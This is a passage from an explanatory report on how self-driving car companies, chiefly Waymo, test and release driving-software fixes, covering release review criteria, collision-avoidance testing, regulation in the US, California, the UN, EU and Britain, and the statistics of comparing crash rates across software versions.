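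The success rate doesn't do that either, since a timeout and a collision both count as one failed route. Driving too slowly doesn't lower it as long as the car arrives in time. With the guard, the share of routes on which the car broke the minimum-speed rule rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, but these violations didn't affect the success rate. A cautious safeguard can still lower the success rate. In a separate comparison in the AutoAgent0 paper, a rule that braked whenever the car got too close to others raised the driving score from 66.7 to 69.5 but cut the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%.

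The 15% is also an uncertain measure of the guard's benefit. The figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard, not the researchers' own runs, so some of the difference may reflect how each team ran the simulator. Each success rate on unfamiliar hazards covers three runs on each of 100 routes. The improvement would be about 3.1 standard errors if all 300 runs were independent, but only 1.8 if the three runs of a route always ended the same way.

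Even if benchmarks put cautious stops in a separate category, they would still need to limit them, because otherwise a parked car would again get the best score.

### A separate limit on impeded progress

A company can cap impeded progress and choose the version with the fewest collisions among those within the cap. In the invented example below, the incumbent and two candidates each attempt 1,000 right turns beside cyclists. One candidate waits longer for cyclists, and the other never moves. The reward is average progress minus a weight times the collision rate. The two benchmark scores assume the cars do everything else perfectly.

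| | Incumbent | Patient candidate | Parked candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Average progress | 95% | 92% | 0% |
| Reward, collision weight 3 | 0.920 | 0.908 | 0 |
| Reward, collision weight 10 | 0.850 | 0.880 | 0 |
| Original NAVSIM score | 0.969 | 0.963 | 0.583 |
| nuPlan score | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0 |
| Limit: at least 90% progress | passes | passes | fails |

With a weight of 3, or with either benchmark score, the incumbent ranks first even though it hits two and a half times as many cyclists as the patient candidate, because losing three percentage points of progress outweighs having six fewer collisions in 1,000 turns. With a limit of 90%, the company would release the patient candidate, because both moving versions pass and it has fewer collisions. A limit of 94% would exclude it, so someone still has to decide where to set the limit. But the company can state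 and defend that decision as the amount of delay it will accept, and no collision record can make up for exceeding that amount.

Waymo measures impeded progress separately in this way. Of the twelve criteria described by Favarò and colleagues, one covers improper stops, slowings and strandings. A stop is temporary, while a stranding means that somebody has to fetch the car. Waymo compares predicted rates, such as the duration of these events relative to the amount of driving, with targets for four things:

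- events near roads that allow high-speed travel
- delays to other vehicles
- trips that the car can't complete, or cases where it can't accept new ones and someone has to recover it away from a depot
- the estimated contribution of these events to the predicted collision rate, with a bound on the estimate

The last item deals with crashes that caution causes. Favarò and colleagues don't give the calculation, but a simple one would multiply the number of needless stops by the chance that a stop leads to a crash. Suppose the candidate in the cyclist example makes 400 more needless stops per 100,000 miles than the incumbent, and between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them end with another car hitting it from behind. That adds between 0.4 and 4 crashes. The fix prevents 8 cases of cutting across a cyclist, but in many of those the cyclist would only have had to brake, so four extra crashes could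 cancel the benefit. A cautious reviewer would use the upper figure until better data narrowed the range.

This arrangement separates crashes from delays and strandings. Crashes caused by needless stops can be weighed against crashes that the fix prevents. Delays and strandings have their own targets, so they aren't hidden in a combined total. However, Waymo doesn't publish its targets, and none of its criteria is a formal gate, so a release can still go ahead if it misses the targets for delays and strandings.

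A target for an average rate can also miss the harm from many cars stopping at once. Ten cars stuck in the same few streets on one evening can block an ambulance, a more serious harm than the annoyance caused by ten stops at different junctions on different days. Waymo partly addresses this by adjusting its benchmark rates to the planned scale of deployment. But testers would have to simulate the whole fleet and the remote workers who answer its requests to predict something like the December outage.

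### Making the cars more assertive

Waymo had been trying to reduce excess caution before the outage. Chris Ludwick, a product director, said its cars had become "confidently assertive" in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). According to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), his reason for the change was that overly passive robotaxis can disrupt traffic. The cars began to hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake sooner.

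Witnesses also described illegal U-turns and cars that slowed at stop signs without halting. One pedestrian told the Journal that a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front on a crosswalk. In WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the presenter also mentioned abrupt lane changes.

These reports show that the cars' behaviour changed and that Waymo intended it to, but they are anecdotes without any measure of exposure. They can't show whether crashes became more or less frequent, or whether the gain in traffic flow was worth the broken rules. For that, Waymo would have to publish rates of needless stops, traffic violations and collisions for the versions before and after the change. (The section on recalls returns to this trade-off with a feature meant to keep cars from blocking school buses.)

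The reports appeared about two weeks before the blackout, so the fleet had already become bolder in everyday traffic when it came to a standstill at dark junctions. The confirmation checks were introduced when the fleet was small, and the general change in driving style had not removed them. An average over ordinary driving could have shown excess caution falling while this rare but disruptive form of it remained in the software.

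## Company release reviews and legal requirements

Waymo's staff consider twelve criteria before they release new software, including impeded progress, predicted collisions and cybersecurity. In the United States, a company's internal review is the only check on most candidate fixes before release, because no regulator has to approve changes to driving software in advance.

### What Waymo reviews

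Favarò and colleagues at Waymo describe the goal of the review as "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual definition of safety in the industry and in regulation. A release can meet this standard and still crash sometimes. Waymo does this review before deploying safety-relevant software updates, expanding into new areas or introducing a new vehicle. Its public summary doesn't define a safety-relevant update, so it is unclear whether every retraining of the controller counts as one.

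| Criterion | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and whether engineers have reduced each one to its target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily attackers could exploit known weaknesses, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable test for each written requirement |
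| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car handles conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Needless stops, slowing and strandings |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and expected rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, from all the other criteria |
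| High-severity assessment | Performance where serious injury is likely, and how often staff discover new situations of this kind |
| Conservative severity estimates | Reported bugs, judged by the worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Risks that remain after mitigation, and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet, and readiness to suspend all or part of the service |

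Some of these criteria measure how the car drives, while others, such as system safety and risk management, largely measure whether staff have completed a process. A candidate could therefore drive well and still lack approval because an analysis is unfinished.

### Predicted collision risk

The assessment of predicted collision risk is the most similar to the comparisons in the earlier sections. Waymo's analysts combine collisions and near-collisions from testing and past operations, including counterfactually simulated ones. They express the result as collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compare it with a human rate adjusted to similar driving conditions. Reviewers consider how confident they can be in the difference and how the car behaves in particular kinds of interaction. They also compare the release with earlier ones and try to trace any change to specific engineering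 work.

Comparing a new release with the previous one takes far more data than comparing it with human drivers. In an invented example, human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, the previous release has 1 and the new release has 1.5. At a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, about 3 million miles are enough to show that the new release beats a known human rate of 4. Showing that it is worse than the previous release takes about 62 million miles for each version. A review could therefore have good evidence that a new release is safer than human drivers but very little evidence on whether it is more dangerous than the previous release.

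Waymo supplements its limited data with miles driven by earlier approved versions, as long as its staff judge that those versions' behavior is still relevant. Templeton makes a similar argument, that successive revisions are alike enough to share a record. According to Favarò and colleagues, how much the reviewers rely on each source depends partly on how much has changed, but there is no published formula.

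The reviewers also receive what Waymo calls a hillclimbing report. Staff use it to compare measures they can update often between releases, and to confirm that a software change has moved performance in the right direction and behaves as expected. A test of a candidate fix has to establish the same things. But the report is only an "informative complement" and isn't one of the twelve criteria.

### Who decides, and how

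Each evaluation method has an owner, a technical expert who recommends targets and writes a report on each release. A steering committee of senior leaders proposes targets based on those recommendations, reads the reports and drafts a recommendation on the release. The Safety Board approves the targets and the release. Staff set or reconfirm the targets before each round of evaluation.

The board has no fixed rule for combining the twelve results. No criterion takes priority over the others, and missing one target doesn't automatically stop a release, although single events have blocked deployments. Favarò and colleagues argue that the final judgement has to be qualitative because nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number.

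That flexibility is useful because an automatic rule would reject many good candidates over noisy results, as happened to the digit-recognition networks that had to pass in every class. But the flexibility also lets people who want to release a fix explain away an inconvenient result, because only the individual targets are set in advance as acceptance rules.

The board decides whether and how to release a change. It can leave out a new capability such as driving in denser fog, release the change gradually across the fleet, cap the total mileage and divide it between cities. For example, it can allow fewer miles in a city with less predictable weather. During the rollout, staff check whether the car performs as the review predicted.

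A mileage cap limits harm much better than it reveals rare faults. Suppose a fix introduces a fault that causes one serious crash per million miles, and the board caps the first stage at 200,000 miles. The expected number of crashes is 0.2, and there is an 82% chance that the fault causes none and goes unnoticed. At 4 million miles a week, the same fault would cause about four serious crashes weekly. The first stage is more informative about common failures. An incumbent that cuts across a cyclist 20 times per 100,000 miles would do so about 40 times in 200,000 miles.

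Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. They want the industry and regulators to agree on what to measure before anyone sets minimum benchmarks. That may explain why there is no common standard, but Waymo could still publish its own figures. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a release met its targets or how far it fell short. They also can't tell whether the targets have become stricter, or how much worse than its predecessor a release is allowed to be.

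### Collision avoidance testing

Waymo has explained one of the twelve criteria, collision avoidance testing, in much more detail. This testing covers emergencies that someone else starts, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Other tests cover sensor failures and conflicts that the Waymo car starts.

The engineers list combinations of road users, positions, traffic controls and manoeuvres, then remove those that can't produce a conflict. They check the list against crash databases and recordings of human driving, and add situations found in road tests. Before the service began in San Francisco and central Phoenix, they found between eight and nine times as many pedestrians there as in suburban Chandler, where Waymo already operated. They added scenarios in which a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk or someone jumps from the back of a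 double-parked lorry.

To check coverage, Waymo's staff reviewed 419 simulated collisions from moments when a test driver had taken over. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* reports that 106 of them (25%) had no equivalent in the scenario collection. The engineers added scenarios to fill these gaps, but the result suggests that even a careful collection leaves out many of the emergencies a car meets in a new city.

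The benchmark is a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. Waymo calls it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Its response time follows a straight line,

T = a + bR,

where *R* is the time that the surprising event takes to develop, and *a* and *b* come from data on human drivers. The engineers can make the benchmark stricter by lowering *a*. At 30 miles an hour, a tenth of a second less means that the car travels 1.3 metres less before it responds. Waymo uses a lower value of *a* for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

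No human drives like the model all the time, because everyone looks away from the road now and then. The model also has an advantage over an attentive human, because the engineers simulate braking, swerving left and swerving right, and count only the best result. A human has to choose one without knowing how it will end. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model removed 84% of the serious-injury risk for the road user who had to respond.

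A useful scenario must be hard enough to separate good driving from bad, but not so hard that nobody could avoid the crash. The engineers test for this by running the model driver with several response times. If slower versions don't fail significantly more often in a group of scenarios, the engineers collect more scenarios for that group. They don't use the candidate's performance to select scenarios, so this step can't favour the candidate.

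Most scenarios use sensor data that Waymo recorded on a test track, with real vehicles or mannequins. Engineers can then alter the positions and speeds to make the conflict more urgent. They build fully synthetic scenes for situations that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as high-speed ones.

Waymo simulates both the candidate and the model driver in every scenario. The score for a group of scenarios rises when the candidate does better than the model, falls when it does worse, and stays the same when their outcomes match. The score therefore counts discordant pairs, with the model driver in place of the incumbent. Waymo scores collisions and likely serious injuries separately. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 5% in a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and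 motorcyclists.

A candidate can score well and still be worse than the version it would replace. Suppose that in one group of scenarios the incumbent beats the model in 30 and loses in 10, for a score of +20. If the candidate also wins 30 but loses 25, its score is +5. It still meets a requirement to be as good as the model, despite losing 15 more scenarios than the incumbent.

The collision count also leaves out impacts to the rear of the Waymo car and impacts while it is stationary. The engineers also don't estimate the risk that a sudden stop causes a crash with someone outside the original conflict. A fix that makes the car brake harder can therefore improve its score while causing more rear-end crashes. The engineers have to use the measures of impeded progress and predicted collision risk to detect that effect.

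### Checking the simulator on a track

Before each launch of a driverless service, Waymo's engineers repeat about 70 of the simulated scenarios on a test track with the same software. They compare the number of collisions and the car's position at each moment. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track and the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. A car that is ahead has usually braked less, so a simulator is more likely to pass if it overstates the risk of collision than if it understates it.

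This pessimism helps prevent the release of a car that brakes worse than expected, but it can make a fix that relies on braking look less effective than it is. The track tests also use soft targets, such as mannequins, which the car can hit safely. These tests provide less evidence about conflicts between vehicles, which made up 52% of the scenarios in the published evaluation.

The engineers also ran the whole test about ten times on unchanged software. In 95% of comparisons, collision scores differed by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in a group, and serious-injury scores by no more than 0.6%. The published evaluation had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, an average of about 370 per group, so randomness in the simulator alone could change a collision score by five or six scenarios.

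### A regression that Waymo accepted

In that 2022 evaluation, the software for San Francisco and Phoenix matched or beat the model driver in both collisions and serious injuries, as the criteria required. But it performed worse than the previous release in one group of scenarios, in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. The previous release braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new one braked earlier and harder, and had more simulated collisions.

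Waymo accepted the change without further testing. The new version still met the criteria, and Waymo's engineers considered its behaviour more conservative. Measured against the model driver, the difference was only one additional collision, because the car's earlier braking also changed when the model driver began to respond.

The decision may well have been right. Passing close to a pedestrian at speed is risky even when it causes no collision, and a difference of one collision is within the simulator's normal variation. But the benchmark had changed along with the candidate. If both the candidate and the model driver hit more pedestrians than before, the score hardly changes. Comparing the two releases directly avoids this problem, and in this case it was this comparison that drew the engineers' attention.

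Waymo can make such comparisons between releases because the scenarios stay fixed. It can also use the scenarios to test individual changes during development. But engineers can overfit their software to scenarios they reuse. The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they occur in traffic, so the test can't show whether a release will crash less often overall.

### What other developers disclose

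Waymo said in 2025 that no other self-driving company had published this much about its release process. Favarò and colleagues mention two lorry developers, Aurora and Gatik, that have published outlines of their safety cases or of how they assess them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aurora's outline divides the argument into claims that its lorries are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The outline sets out what Aurora thinks it has to show but does not include the evidence for a particular release.

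Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has published safety reports describing its vehicle's backup systems and its testing methods. Wayve, a British developer of learned controllers, has published research on generating simulated driving scenes for training and testing. These publications explain the tools but not the results a candidate must achieve.

Tesla publishes average distances between crashes for its driver-assistance software. These averages cover many software versions and road types, so they can't isolate the effect of an update. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) contrasts Waymo's openness with Tesla's attempts to keep basic data from the public. None of this shows which company tests its fixes best, since a company can test thoroughly without publishing the results.

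### Audits and criticism of safety cases

Waymo's safety case mainly concerns its process. Waymo argues that each successive release will be free of unreasonable risk if staff apply the methods and governance consistently. An undetected weakness in the process could therefore affect every release that passes through it.

In 2025 the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages its safety case. Its auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff, and Waymo (2025) reports that the programme followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and met the international standard ISO 15026-2. TÜV SÜD also audited the remote assistance programme, visiting for several days to watch it at work. These audits provide independent evidence that Waymo follows its written procedures, but they don't show that its unpublished targets are strict enough or that any particular fix worked.

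The audits were voluntary. CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings* praises Waymo for doing more than the rules require and doubts that its competitors, especially Tesla, will do the same.

Critics of safety cases have long argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them. The official inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people, found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, blamed a widespread assumption among those involved that the aircraft was safe anyway. A company that wants to launch a product has a reason to make the same assumption.

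At Waymo, certified safety experts who did not develop the evaluation methods write the safety case and look for reasons why its claims might fail. The owners of those methods check the description, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This makes it harder for engineers to approve their own work, but all of these people work for Waymo.

Koopman and Widen (2023) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a lower average crash rate doesn't make a car acceptable if it drives negligently or shifts risk onto vulnerable people. Favarò and colleagues answer that there is no need to choose between average rates and conduct in single events, and that their criteria cover both. Their separate criteria for traffic rules and vulnerable road users support this answer, but the Safety Board decides how much weight to give those criteria against a good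 average.

### US federal law

None of the laws described here requires statistical proof that a fix works. Under the federal self-certification system in the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and no agency approves the vehicle before sale. No federal standard specifies how well an ADS must drive, and a company doesn't need permission to replace one version of a learned controller with another.

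When a company determines that its cars have a safety defect, the law requires it to report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify owners and provide a free remedy. This is a recall, even if the remedy is a software update that the cars download. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and order a recall.

The company's report describes the defect, the events that led to its discovery and the planned remedy. Later reports give the number of vehicles that have received the remedy. A completion rate of 100% means every car has the new software, but it doesn't show that the software has removed the fault. If failures continue, NHTSA can investigate whether the remedy is adequate. So the agency usually examines whether a fix works after its release, often because there has been another failure.

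When a company improves how its cars turn beside cyclists, the update is a recall remedy if the company decides that the old behaviour posed an unreasonable risk. If it sees no safety defect in the old version, it can release the same code without a report. Recall records therefore cover only some of the fixes that companies make.

Federal guidance on ADS is voluntary, and NHTSA began updating it in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists safety cases, verification and validation among the possible chapters of the new version. NHTSA plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027.

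### California's permits

California requires companies to have a permit to deploy automated vehicles, and it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), requires applicants to describe a safety case covering areas such as artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case. The company also certifies that it has tested its vehicles and is satisfied, based on the results, that they are safe.

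For most passenger vehicles, a first application requires at least 50,000 miles of testing on public roads. The regulations don't require those miles to be free of crashes. Even if they were, the zero-failure bound would allow a crash rate of up to 60 per million miles, more than ten times Waymo's rate of reported crashes. The testing shows that a company has some experience on the roads where it wants to operate, but 50,000 miles is far too few to establish that the car is safe.

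A company must apply for an amended permit before it adds a new area, road type or vehicle model, raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles an hour, changes its operating hours or removes a stated restriction. The application needs an updated safety case and usually another 25,000 test miles. Changes to the driving software are not on this list, so a company could retrain the whole controller without applying, provided that the cars kept to the conditions in the permit.

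Expanding the operating area can involve a second agency. After the DMV approved an expansion in November 2025, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, to approve an updated safety plan (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*). The DMV's new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech.

The DMV has stronger powers once a problem appears. A company must send it a copy of any federal defect report on the day it files the report. The DMV can reduce the fleet, the area or the hours of operation, or require a person in the car. It can immediately suspend vehicles under an open recall of their driving system.

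To have an operational restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has corrected the deficiencies. After a suspension, the DMV must verify that the company has described the correction and be satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem. The regulations set no sample size, confidence level or maximum failure rate, so officials decide how much evidence is enough. They could ask for a paired comparison with the old version but are not required to.

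### UN rules on software updates and automated driving

In Europe and many other countries, a government authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and that approval may no longer apply after a software change. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers such changes. It requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing updates, which records the software versions in each vehicle and identifies which functions an update affects. If an update affects an approved function, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority, which can require new tests. The regulation also requires precautions in case an installation fails.

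Identifying the affected functions is hard when the change is a retrained network. A manufacturer could record every version and still fail to notice that a fix for right turns had changed how the car behaves at pedestrian crossings. The regulation provides a way to trace and control updates but doesn't set a test of whether the new version drives better.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS). The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries can incorporate into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, which provides for official approval that participating countries recognise. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the required level of safety as at least that of a competent human driver.

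The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits systems that differ widely in design and operate in different places. It also means the manufacturer has to propose much of the evidence for its own product, and the quality of the assessment depends on how well the authority can challenge that evidence.

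Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The global technical regulation has no direct effect in the United States. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked the public how the draft might relate to future federal action. How to treat later software changes also remains under discussion, since the UN working group's May 2026 report lists "system updates and thresholds" among its topics (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

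### The EU and Britain

The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, performance tests alone are not enough for such complex systems. Manufacturers must also operate a safety management system and document that the automated driving system (ADS) is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime.

The regulation, as adopted in 2022, is unusual in including a numerical criterion for introducing a system to the market. The indicative figure is one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or nearly three and a half years for 1,000 cars driving day and night. Manufacturers may use other measures and methods if they can justify them. The figure also applies to the risk of the whole system, so a company could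 meet it even if a fix had no effect.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024, but most of its authorisation scheme still depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government set a target of introducing the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with pilots of passenger services before then. Under the Act, an authorised company takes responsibility for how the car drives, and withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel to an acceptable standard of safety and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

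The government must write more detailed safety principles that aim for safer roads overall and for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". This benchmark is demanding for a first release, since many human drivers are not always careful and competent. Because the benchmark is fixed, a later release can meet it and still be less safe than the version it replaces, if that version was very safe, unless the regulations also require a comparison between the two.

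## What crash records from working fleets show about a change

Because the law requires little proof before release, a fix often gets its first large test in ordinary traffic. Waymo's cars have now driven far enough without a human driver to support firm comparisons with human drivers, but judging a single software release from the same crashes is much harder.

### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

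*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers, divided into eleven crash types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The study was peer reviewed, and Waymo now applies the same methods to newer data on a public website.

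The September 2026 update covers 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June. According to Waymo, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The figures count every crash in which someone was hurt, whoever was at fault. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts, with the human rate treated as known.

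| Injury crashes | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

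Waymo's cars had 3 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with an expected 58. That is 95% fewer, with an interval from 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

The human rate comes from police-reported crashes and traffic counts in the same counties. Waymo's analysts leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. They also raise the human injury count because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. That estimate is national and may not fit these cities, but without the adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%.

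### Independent analyses and objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Per million miles, it found 1.28 crashes that a driver would normally report to the police, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

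The results varied widely by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's website shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, its best result in any city. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but the measured benefit depends heavily on what analysts count.

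IIHS also judged that a human driver would have reported only 22% of the crashes in 736 federal crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a written rule to a similar set of reports and got 27%. That difference would noticeably change the crash rate, but it wouldn't eliminate a gap of 68%.

Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so the analysis can include every ADS operator. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the ADS vehicle hit the car ahead about once for every eight times it was hit from behind, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one. The mix of crash types can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often overall, but these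 results are in the same direction as Waymo's.

Critics also object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so some of the gap may come from automatic emergency braking and other equipment that any new car has (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). Waymo's best answer is an insurance study covering 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models, so newer equipment seems to explain little of the gap.

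Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers over about a million miles, while Cruise had a higher rate than the human drivers over less than a million miles. Waymo says no public source has crash and mileage data on ride-hail drivers for enough kinds of outcome to repeat this comparison at scale.

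Driverless cars often travel with nobody inside to injure. Jang found no passengers in 52% of driverless crashes and estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes injury. But airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent than for human drivers. The lack of passengers therefore can't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

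Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, raises the objection most relevant to excess caution. According to Infobae, he argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. On a related question, Waymo points out that its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car. However, the comparison covers only crashes involving contact with the Waymo car. It would leave out a crash in which a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist, as well as the delay to everyone behind the robotaxi.

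### Why a good average can hide a bad release

Waymo's main results pool all driverless miles to date, including those driven by software it replaced years ago. The company explains that dividing the miles into smaller groups reduces statistical power, and that researchers commonly pool different versions when they study technologies such as emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes, but it means a new release changes the average only slowly.

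Suppose a release doubles the rate of injury crashes and Waymo withdraws it after two weeks. At 4 million miles a week, the cars would have about 11 injury crashes in those two weeks instead of 5. The rate over the whole record would rise from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%.

A rare failure is even harder to detect. Federal records show 797 Waymo crashes in six months, according to Infobae. If one kind of failure causes 1% of them, or about 8, a release that doubles the crashes from that failure raises the total by only 1%, to 805. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 28 in either direction.

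Detecting a 1% rise in the crash rate requires about 124,000 crashes under each version, by the two-rate calculation in the section on exposure. Collecting that many would take more than 150 years at the present number of crashes, with half the fleet on each version. If analysts count only the kind of failure affected by the change, they need about 19 failures under the old version and 37 under the new one, which would take a little over two years. But they can do this only after someone suspects that particular kind of failure.

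The same limit applies to proving that a fix works. Waymo's whole record contains nine crashes that injured a cyclist. Showing that a candidate halves such crashes would require each version to drive about 1.1 billion miles, which would take the fleet more than ten years.

### Old and new versions on the same streets

A staged rollout can serve as an experiment if the company chooses at random which cars receive the candidate. Both versions then drive in the same cities, weather and traffic, and any lasting difference in their crash rates is due to the software or to chance. A company that doesn't choose at random is likely to start in the easiest areas, which makes the candidate look safer than it is.

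Randomly choosing which cars run the candidate does not ensure a fair comparison if the two versions get different trips. A cautious candidate takes longer on each trip, so at busy times the dispatch system may assign it fewer passengers and different routes. The company can prevent this by assigning trips without regard to the version. It can also count the trips that a car failed to finish. It also helps if the staff who classify crashes don't know which version was driving.

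A smaller first stage puts the candidate on fewer vehicles, but results take longer because the candidate accumulates miles more slowly. Showing that a candidate halves reported crashes takes about twelve weeks if 5% of the fleet has it, compared with a little over three weeks with an even split. Counting milder events gives results sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate-to-large changes in the rate of low-severity events, which Waymo uses to track long-term improvement.

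The two groups of cars can also affect each other. If a candidate hesitates at a junction, the incumbents behind it have to stop too, and a rear-end crash between the two versions would count against both. Some problems appear only when most of the fleet runs the new software. A trial on 5% of the cars might not have revealed the queue for remote help that built up in the San Francisco outage. To measure such effects, a company could switch a whole city between versions on randomly chosen days, but it would then have far fewer independent units to compare.

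### Comparing before and after

If every car receives the update at about the same time, crash records can only be compared before and after it. The update's apparent effect then includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

For example, a fleet's crash rate can change because its mix of cities changes. Waymo has 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. If a fleet with these rates divides its miles equally between the two cities, its average is 0.71. If it then expands in Los Angeles until three quarters of its miles are there, the average rises 11%, to 0.79, with the same software. Comparing each city with itself removes this effect, but routes and hours also change within a city. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for location but not for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages.

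A fix is also likely to follow an unusually bad period. Suppose the cars cut dangerously across cyclists twice a month on average. By chance alone, about one month in sixty will have six or more cases. If engineers respond to such a month with a fix that does nothing, the next month will probably have about two cases, and the fix will seem to have prevented two thirds of them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To avoid being misled by it, the analyst can use a longer period before the fix for comparison and leave out the cluster that prompted the fix.

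Changes in reporting rules can also produce a false improvement. Until June 2025, companies had to report ADS crashes with any property damage. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), they no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits the ADS car and the expected damage is $1,000 or less, unless it meets a more serious criterion, such as a tow-away or an airbag deployment. Waymo (2025) mentions the change in its release notes. Software released that summer would seem to reduce minor crashes even if it had no effect. The crashes no longer reported include gentle bumps from behind, which are among the most likely results of a candidate that stops too often.

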